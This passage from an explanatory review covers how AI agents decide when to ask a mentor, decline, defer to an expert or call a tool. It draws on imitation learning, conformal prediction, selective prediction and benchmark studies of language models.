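| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

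ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than SafeDAgger but used more than twice as many human actions. Having more help to learn from may explain part of its success, but it can't explain all of it, because the version without the novelty test received nearly as many human actions and did much worse. The full method also did better than the version that relied on ensemble disagreement alone. Hoque and colleagues argue that a robot can be in a familiar position where a small error still ruins the task, such as when it has to grip the ring.

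A person sets roughly how often ThriftyDAgger asks for help by choosing a budget, here 1% of time steps. The method then sets each threshold so that about 1% of the situations visited so far exceed it. The robot's estimates determine only which situations prompt a request. A developer could give an assistant a similar budget for questions, but the right budget would still depend on how much the assistant doesn't know.

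With these methods, the learner doesn't learn when to ask by copying the expert, so even an expert who never asks for help can train a learner that does. But the expert's answers are still demonstrations, so if they depend on something only the expert can see, the imitation gap remains.

### How fast the questions can taper off

Theorists have asked whether an agent can become self-sufficient without ever making a disastrous mistake. They usually give the agent a mentor, meaning a person or trusted program that chooses the action when the agent asks.

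*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with many hypotheses about how its world works. The agent keeps the most probable ones until they cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to defer to a mentor, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor acts if its result under these two hypotheses would exceed the agent's worst-case result by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

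The agent provably does at least as well as the mentor eventually, and its probability of deferring tends to zero, though the proofs give no rate. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never be the first to cause any given event from a broad class. For each such event, one hypothesis predicts that all reward will stop once it happens. An agent pessimistic enough to consider this hypothesis gives any plan that causes the event a worst-case value of zero, so it chooses another plan or defers. The proofs assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is intractable for all but very simple sets of hypotheses.

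Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give a rate for an agent that only imitates. It considers several likely models of its demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The probability left over is its chance of asking:

P(ask) = 1 − Σₐ minₘ P(action a | model m)

If one model gives a refund 90% and a replacement 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the minimums are 60% and 10%. These add up to 70%, so the agent asks the remaining 30% of the time. If both models give each option 50%, the agent never asks, because the rule, like BALD, depends on disagreement between the models and not on chance.

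The expected sum of P(ask)³ over all time is finite, so the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). This guarantee assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the agent started with.

In a toy simulation, the agent learned to recommend restaurants to three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged 487 questions and about 12,300 recommendations per run, and no client quit. The theorem shows that questions must eventually become rare, but it doesn't explain why there were so few here, because its limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 10⁵⁰ if the models start out equally likely.

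In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first prove that an agent that asks for help on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one region reveals nothing about the others. The agent has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

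Escaping this result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues also assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent usually follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but it asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then approaches the mentor's. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

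Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee to reward. The agent's average shortfall from the mentor tends to zero even when mistakes are permanent, and its questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, over a million steps the agent would ask on

- 3% of steps if one number describes a situation
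- 53% if ten numbers do
- 93% if a hundred do

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the growth is barely slower than T when n is large. They suggest that starting with existing data, instead of no knowledge, could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their proof also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build.

### Asking in order to learn and asking in order to act

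These results don't transfer directly to a deployed assistant, because a learner can use an answer many times, while an agent that only needs to act uses it once. If the shop's agent is 95% confident, asking the specialist is worth 0.25 points for the current customer, less than the half point deducted for asking. If three more customers will ask the same question and the agent will remember the answer, the answer is worth 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, so the agent should ask. But if the agent doesn't remember earlier conversations, it gains only 0.25 points. It will also be just as unsure the next time, so it has no reason to ask less often over time, unlike the learners in the theorems.

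In the kettle case, by contrast, asking whether the customer wants a refund teaches a learner nothing about the next customer, but the agent serving this customer has to decide whether to give one. At the shop's stakes, the answer is worth 2.5 points to that agent. A developer who used BALD to decide when an assistant should ask its users questions would therefore remove some of the most useful ones.

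Rules based on disagreement also fail when every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues' agent would act without asking if all the models it considered plausible led to the same wrong action. Their theorem makes this unlikely only because it assumes that the true model is in the set. That is a strong assumption for a language model, which can repeat the same false answer in every sample.

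A learner's estimates of its own uncertainty are also least reliable at the start, when it most needs them. Lewis and Gale thought their method's hardest requirement might be getting usable estimates from very few examples, and they noted that a single classifier tends to underestimate its uncertainty. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that EPIG, too, ignores how a new label would improve the model's hyperparameters, the settings that shape its predictions and its uncertainty about them. A newly deployed agent should therefore ask more often than its own uncertainty estimates would justify, until its developer has checked those estimates against results.

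The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues provide a partial safeguard by also asking at random, even in familiar situations. Suppose the shop's agent is certain of the wrong warranty period for a kettle. It would never ask out of doubt, but if it sent a random 1% of its confident answers to the specialist, it would discover the mistake after about 100 customers, on average, had asked about that warranty.

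## Declining to answer and handing a case to someone else

An unsure agent with nothing worth looking up can still decline to answer or hand the case to someone else. C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline in papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970. A machine reading a smudged digit could either name it or reject it. Chow's rule is to answer when the probability of the most likely answer is at least

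1 − (cost of declining − cost of a right answer) / (cost of a wrong answer − cost of a right answer)

At the shop's stakes, with no penalty for declining, this gives the same threshold of 0.8 as the formula from Heckerman and colleagues.

Chow also worked out how errors trade off against refusals. Cases at a confidence threshold of 0.8 have a 20% chance of being wrong, so declining 100 more of them prevents about 20 errors and gives up about 80 right answers. At a threshold of 0.95, declining another 100 prevents only about five errors and gives up about 95 right answers.

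### Coverage and risk

In selective prediction, a model may decline some cases. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage. Plotting selective risk at each level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose an agent makes ten predictions, ranked here from most to least confident.

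| Rank | Confidence | Result | Coverage if it stops here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

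The average height of this curve is 15%. If the ranking were random, the expected risk would be 30% at every level of coverage. If all seven right answers came first, the average would be 6%. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show whether they are calibrated.

Chow's threshold depends on calibration. At the shop's stakes, a threshold of 0.8 means answering the first six questions, which scores 5 − 4 = 1 point. Answering all ten would score 7 − 12 = −5, and stopping after three would score 3. But ten cases are far too few to justify moving the threshold to 0.95.

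With more cases, a developer can choose a threshold that limits the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv did this for image recognition in 2017. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering almost 60% of cases. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.)

### Asking for help when several actions are plausible

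Conformal prediction is a method for turning a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it, and the most common version has four steps:

1. Collect n calibration cases with known right answers, which the model did not train on.
2. For each case, record how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε. Sort the recorded scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
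4. In a new case, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is, it is no larger than q, and the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

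Ren, Dixit and colleagues used the method in 2023 for KnowNo, a robot planner that decides when to ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible next actions as lettered options and adds "an option not listed here". The model's probabilities for the letters go through step 4. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if both bowls remain, it asks a person to choose.

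A task with several steps needs one threshold for the whole sequence. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. In tests on simulated and real robots, the success rate with human help stayed close to the chosen target.

How often KnowNo asks for help depends on how well its model did on the calibration tasks. A weaker model gives lower probabilities to the right actions, so q rises, more options stay in the prediction set, and the robot asks more often. A model trained to imitate a demonstrator would ask as often as the demonstrator did, however weak the model was.

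The robot is guaranteed to complete at least a share 1 − ε of tasks, averaged over calibration sets and new tasks. This guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly when asked and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It does not limit the number of questions, since an uninformative model can meet the target by keeping every option.

The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of task separately. If 90% of requests are clear, and the set contains the right action for 99% of those but only 10% of the ambiguous ones, the overall rate is still just above 90%.

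The error rate when the robot acts alone can also be much higher than ε. Suppose ε is 10% and the robot acts alone on 20% of tasks. If all the misses occur on those tasks, half of its unsupervised actions are wrong. A developer who cares about unsupervised mistakes should therefore also check selective risk.

The guarantee fails if new tasks differ from the calibration tasks, such as when the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar objects. It also does not account for how serious an error is, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting the wrong snack on a plate. A developer can choose a smaller ε for dangerous tasks, but needs enough calibration examples of those tasks to support it.

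### Comparing the agent with the expert

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, but when an agent hands over a case, the result also depends on whether the person who receives it gets it right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel made this point in 2018 in *Predict Responsibly*, which introduced learning to defer. An expert may have information the model lacks, but may also be unreliable or biased on some kinds of case. A model that learns where the expert does well can use that to decide which cases to hand over.

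If a mistake carries the same penalty whoever makes it, the shop's agent should hand over a case only when the specialist's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than ten percentage points. A smaller improvement isn't worth the half point lost by asking. Suppose the specialist is no longer always right, and the agent faces two requests. In the first, a customer needs a replacement part sent today, so the agent can't decline, and the photos of the broken appliance barely show the damage. In the second, a customer asks about the warranty on a discontinued model.

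| Request | Agent's chance of being right | Specialist's chance of being right | Net gain from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the part | 45% | 50% | −0.25 |
| State the warranty | 85% | 99% | 0.20 |

The agent should keep the first case, even though it will probably get it wrong, because the specialist can't see much more in the photos than it can. The specialist does have the old warranty terms on file, so the agent should hand over the second case even though it would probably get it right. An agent that handed over the cases it was least certain about would do the opposite. An agent that copied an employee who knows the old warranties as well as the specialist does would keep both cases, whether or not the agent knew the warranties itself.

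In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train a model to make the comparison. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimise, for each training case,

−log p(right answer) − [expert was right] × log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's probability becomes proportional to its chance of being right, and the probability of "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance and the expert has an 80% chance, the model gives them 0.6/1.8 = 33% and 0.8/1.8 = 44%, so it defers.

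This method requires records of both the expert's decision and the correct answer for each case. Many organisations have only the expert's decision. If a developer treats that decision as the correct answer, the expert appears never to make mistakes, and the model learns to defer too often.

### Which language models decline when they don't know

A test of declining should show how much a model knows and what it does when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions are difficult and have short factual answers, in subjects such as law, health and software. Models have no search tool. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. The two main measures are

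accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The second denominator includes refusals and partly right answers as well as wrong ones. A third measure, now called the net score, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. By Chow's rule, answering whenever its confidence exceeds 50% should give a model its highest net score.

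When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Later that month, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the new leader, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hallucination rate of 88%.

Models have since improved greatly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000 that excludes questions most models were by then answering correctly. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* therefore warns against comparing old and new scores directly. At the start of November 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best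 net score, at 54.

The definitions make it possible to work out roughly how often two of these models were wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Excluding partly right answers, Claude Fable 5.1 had about 90% coverage and 24% selective risk, while Gemini 4 Carbon had about 63% coverage and 7% selective risk. If each wrong answer deducted 4 points, as at the shop, Fable would average about −0.2 points per question and Carbon about +0.4.

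This doesn't prove that Carbon is better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly. We have only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve, and Fable might do as well as Carbon if it declined the third of questions it was least certain about. The hallucination rate has a similar weakness, because a model can reach 0% by declining everything. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth out of 36 on the original net score.

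A model that knows more can also guess more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net scores. The older model's refusals might be more useful for an agent with a search tool, since each one marks a question to look up.

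Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tests what models do when a question has none or can't be answered as asked. It combines 20 datasets that include questions nobody can answer yet, questions with false premises and mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. Across 20 models, larger ones were little better at declining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is most common. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

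These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. But a low hallucination rate on obscure facts wouldn't show that a model can detect when a problem lacks a necessary number, because that is a different skill from detecting when it can't recall a date.

### Each model has its own hand-over point

Two models with the same chance of being right can differ in how readily they hand over a case. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured this in eight models, using records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

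Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It was also told how accurate a simple rule was in such cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. The researchers varied the stated accuracy to see how often each model handed cases over as its chance of being right changed.

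If acting on a right prediction incurs no loss, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − (loss from handing over / loss from a wrong action). In the main test, the instructions did not specify these losses, so each model had to supply its own threshold. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results to find this threshold, which they took as the accuracy at which the model would hand over half its cases. The last column below uses the formula in reverse to show how many times worse a mistake would have to be than a hand-over to justify that threshold.

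| Model | Accuracy at which it hands over half its cases | Implied cost of a mistake, in hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None high enough |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most cases even if it were certain to be right. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. At the shop, where a mistake costs ten times as much as a hand-over, GPT-5-nano would be close to the right threshold of 90%, and GPT-5-mini would act on many cases it should hand over. The straight line is a rough summary,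 because some models didn't hand over steadily fewer cases as accuracy rose.

The researchers also removed the accuracy statement and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it handed cases over. If a model handed over 30% of cases, they looked up the stated accuracy that had produced the same rate. The inferred beliefs averaged between 76% and 97% across models, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, at 80% against 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 on some comments.

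A model's confidence did not predict its threshold for handing a case over. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy, yet it was among the models that handed cases over most readily. A developer therefore has to measure both, because correcting a model's confidence would not change its threshold.

Stating the costs helped some models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of them that a wrong action cost four times as much as a hand-over, so acting was the better choice only when the chance of being right was above 75%. They counted how often each model made the better choice.

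| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the statement, calculating the expected cost of acting and comparing it with the cost of handing the case over. The model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

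Without the accuracy statement, the model kept doing the arithmetic but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans, because the exact accuracy rarely matters when a mistake counts for very much or very little. When a mistake counted as much as four hand-overs, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

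The experiment also didn't account for the expert's mistakes. The right answer was whatever people had decided or preferred, so the person receiving a case counted as right by definition. A deployed agent would also need to estimate how often that person is wrong.

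## When language models should call a tool or search

An unsure agent can often look something up or run a calculation before it considers declining or handing over the case. One of the earliest methods for teaching language models to use tools already tied each call to the model's own predictions. For Toolformer, in 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues had a model insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. They kept a call for training only if

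loss without the tool's result − loss with the result ≥ a set threshold

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the words that come next. Suppose a text says that 347 kettles at £86 each brought in £29,842. If the model can't multiply, a calculator call just before the total makes those digits much easier to predict, so the call stays. If the model can already work out the total, the call gains almost nothing and is dropped. No demonstrator decides when to call, so the calls fit the model's own gaps.

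Later systems made the decision while the model was writing. In FLARE, also from 2023, the model drafts its next sentence. If any token in the draft has a low probability, the program searches and the model rewrites the sentence. Self-RAG instead trained a model to write a special marker when it should search. A second model, trained on GPT-4's judgements of when a search was needed, placed the markers in the training text, so the first model learned to follow those judgements. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a 2026 survey, describes a further step, fine-tuning agents to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

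In *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) propose the principle that the boundary for using tools should coincide with the boundary of what the agent knows. A later version, *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), argues that an agent should call a tool if and only if its own reasoning can't resolve its remaining epistemic uncertainty.

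The principle rightly makes tool use depend on the particular agent, but it leaves out the costs and stakes that also determine whether a call is worth making.

### How often calls match the need

Cheng and colleagues tested how closely models follow this principle. They gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted the tool as necessary on a question if the model got any of ten unaided answers wrong. The table shows needless calls and missed calls as shares of all questions.

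| Model | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: missed | Arithmetic: total | Facts: needless | Facts: missed | Facts: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 41.7% | 13.2% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 26.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% | 14.9% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 32.8% |

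No single bias explains these errors. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but searched slightly too little, so an instruction to use tools less would have improved its calculator use and worsened its search. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator on 25% of the problems that required it and 31% of those it could solve alone, so it would have done better by choosing problems at random.

The totals are hard to compare across models because they depend on how often each model needs a tool. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 14% of the problems, so if it had never used the calculator, its total would have been 14% instead of 42%.

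### How strict the label is

A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. The number of attempts therefore affects how many questions count as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 15, the average share of such questions rose from 26% to 35% for arithmetic and from 23% to 31% for facts.

The label can also be too lenient. A model that is right only 75% of the time has a 6% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row, and the tool would then be labeled unnecessary. At the shop, an agent with that accuracy should ask the specialist.

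The researchers also allowed some randomness in the ten unaided answers, but had the models take their most probable action when tools were available. Some of the failures that made a tool "necessary" may therefore come from randomness that was absent when the models decided whether to call one.

The label also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does. A calculator call takes little time or compute, so most of Qwen3-8B's 1,526 needless calls probably did little harm. Llama-3.2-3B's 1,559 missed calls are more serious because they were on problems it couldn't solve reliably.

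### Where the errors arise

To find out why calls don't match needs, Cheng and colleagues trained two probes on each model's internal activity. One predicted whether the model needed a tool, and the other whether it would call one. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In arithmetic, the need probe scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers of most models. It passed 0.4 in far fewer places for factual questions, whose wording reveals less about their difficulty. The call probe scored above 0.4 almost everywhere.

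Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. At the point where the model generates its first word, the two directions were almost at right angles. They should line up if the model called a tool whenever its internal activity indicated a need for one. In a check on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine of the angle between them was −0.02 for arithmetic and 0.03 for facts (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

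The researchers then traced each error in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. By far the most common was what they call the knowing-doing gap, where the need probe was right but the model did the opposite. This happened even when the probe's prediction was nearly certain.

To correct this, they forced a call when the probe predicted that one was needed and blocked calls when it didn't. On questions the probe wasn't trained on, mismatches fell as follows.

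| Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 42% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts | 30% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 38% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 29% | 16% |

The probe now makes every decision, so the last column is its error rate. Qwen3-8B's 20% on facts is a modest improvement on the roughly 26% it would get by never searching. These figures measure agreement with the label, not how many final answers became correct.

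When Cheng and colleagues instead asked the models to say yes or no to whether they needed a tool before starting, the correlation between the answers and actual need was never above 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B said it didn't need one for any of the 817 factual questions, and then never searched. In most tests the models acted on what they had said. So the main failure is in recognizing when a tool is needed if we treat the model's own statement as its knowledge, but in acting on that knowledge if we use a probe's reading.

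### Telling agents to use tools sparingly

The easiest way for a developer to reduce tool calls is to ask the model to make fewer. Sun and colleagues tested this with When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 simulated environments with tools such as a calculator, a document search and a program runner. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Some hard tasks concern invented places and events, so no model can have memorised the answers. Without tools, six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones.

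Given tools and no special instructions, the models each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. The researchers then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly.

They also trained a probe for each model on 900 tasks to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. Based on the prediction, the program began the model's reply with a statement that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool, and the model wrote the rest. The table shows changes from the models' normal behaviour, with accuracy in percentage points.

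| Model | Calls, told to be sparing | Accuracy, told to be sparing | Calls, with probe | Accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −77% | −18.5 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −54% | −16.3 | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −20% | −0.8 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −23% | +2.0 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −22% | +1.1 | −34% | +5.2 |

Across all six models, including Qwen3-1.7B, the probe cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points. Accuracy fell sharply for one Llama model and rose for the other. The added sentence often had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

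The instruction harmed the smaller Qwen models most because it suppressed necessary calls along with needless ones. For Qwen3-4B, each skipped call on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as one on an easy task. But the same prompting slightly improved the Llama models.

The probe also did better at a similar number of calls. With a stricter threshold, Qwen3-14B made 907 calls and got 85.8% of tasks right, compared with 1,020 calls and 77.3% when it was told to make calls sparingly.

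Having a model reason about whether it needed a tool was less reliable. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call.

Even demonstrations matched to a model's own abilities didn't teach it when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples, with direct answers where it had succeeded alone and tool calls where it had failed. It then averaged 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94. The researchers note that other training methods might work better.

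### Does a readable signal show that the model knows?

A successful probe shows that an outside classifier can predict a model's failures from its internal activity. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools, which is a stronger claim, because a classifier could predict these failures without the model itself knowing about them.

The probe may partly be detecting how hard a task looks. Long numbers and unfamiliar names tend to make a task hard, and the model has to represent them just to read the question. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Qwen3-4B got 82.2% of tasks right with 0.47 calls per task when steered by this second probe, and 84.8% right with 0.46 calls per task when steered by the probe trained on the model's own failures.

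The model's own record therefore helped, but apparent difficulty could explain much of the benefit. The original probes still predicted failure within each of the three difficulty levels, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.96, so they detected more than the level itself. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the signal to be independent of surface cues.

The signal was weaker on ordinary questions. Across six sets of factual questions, the When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80 without retraining. Probes retrained on each set still cut searches by at least half on three of them while slightly raising accuracy. But a probe that relies on apparent difficulty will miss questions that look easy but that this model gets wrong.

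Researchers can show that a model uses a signal by changing the signal and checking whether the model's behaviour changes with it. Cheng and colleagues corrected between 94.5% and 100% of wrong decisions in arithmetic by shifting the internal activity of two models along the call direction. They didn't run the same test on the need direction, because no model output faithfully reveals whether the model has registered a need, so they describe their evidence for that direction as correlational.

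*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds that the prompt that sets up the agent creates a default towards calling tools, which the meaning of the user's request can suppress. This default could explain why models call tools on easy tasks, even if they make no judgement of their own ability.

### When a needed call doesn't help

A model may need help that its tool can't provide. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore measured separately whether a model needed a tool and whether using it improved the answer. They asked GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 subjects from real chat logs, with and without web search. Searching improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32% of those that were already good.

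The researchers then trained small classifiers on the internal activity of six open models. The classifiers predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, but were much less reliable at predicting whether a call would help. Wu and colleagues point out that need depends only on the model and the task, while the benefit of a call also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. Predicting need therefore captures only part of the value of information.

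A classifier outside the model can also judge whether a call is worth making. In *ToolGate*, Liu and colleagues trained one that uses only the text of an agent's work so far, the call it proposes, and simple details such as whether it has already used that tool. If the classifier predicts little benefit, the program skips the call. With one model, this cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question. Across two models, token costs fell to between 64% and 69% of their original level, and average accuracy stayed roughly the same.

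### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these findings come from open models, many of them small, but Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on the 500 descriptions.

| Policy for GPT-5.5 | Share of questions searched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.85 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.86 |
| Model decides | 32% | 0.85 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 39% | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 searched at close to the ideal rate but gained nothing, so its problem was choosing which cases to search on. The hindsight score uses the better of two results, chosen after both are known, so no real policy could be expected to reach it.

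*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared what 18 models said about tools with what they did. One part of the test had 398 tasks that the researchers classed as needing no tool, such as translating or summarising a text. In one run, they asked each model which tools it would need, and in another they let it work normally with tools available.

| Model | Said it needed no tool | Used no tool | Said it needed none but used one |
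|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 46% | 10% |

The gap between judgement and action also appears in stronger models, and here it can be seen without a probe. GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5 by both measures. Needless calls often didn't harm the result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96% of these tasks right with reasoning on. Their main drawback was the time and money they took.

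This test uses the same labels for every model, so a call labeled needless might have helped a particular model. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent that searches also has to decide when to give up. One useless result is weak evidence against a source, since a reworded query may work, but a long run of useless results is strong evidence. Suppose half of an agent's sources never return anything useful, and each search of the others has a 50% chance of helping. After one useless result from a source, the next search of it has a 17% chance of helping. After five in a row, the chance is 1.5%.

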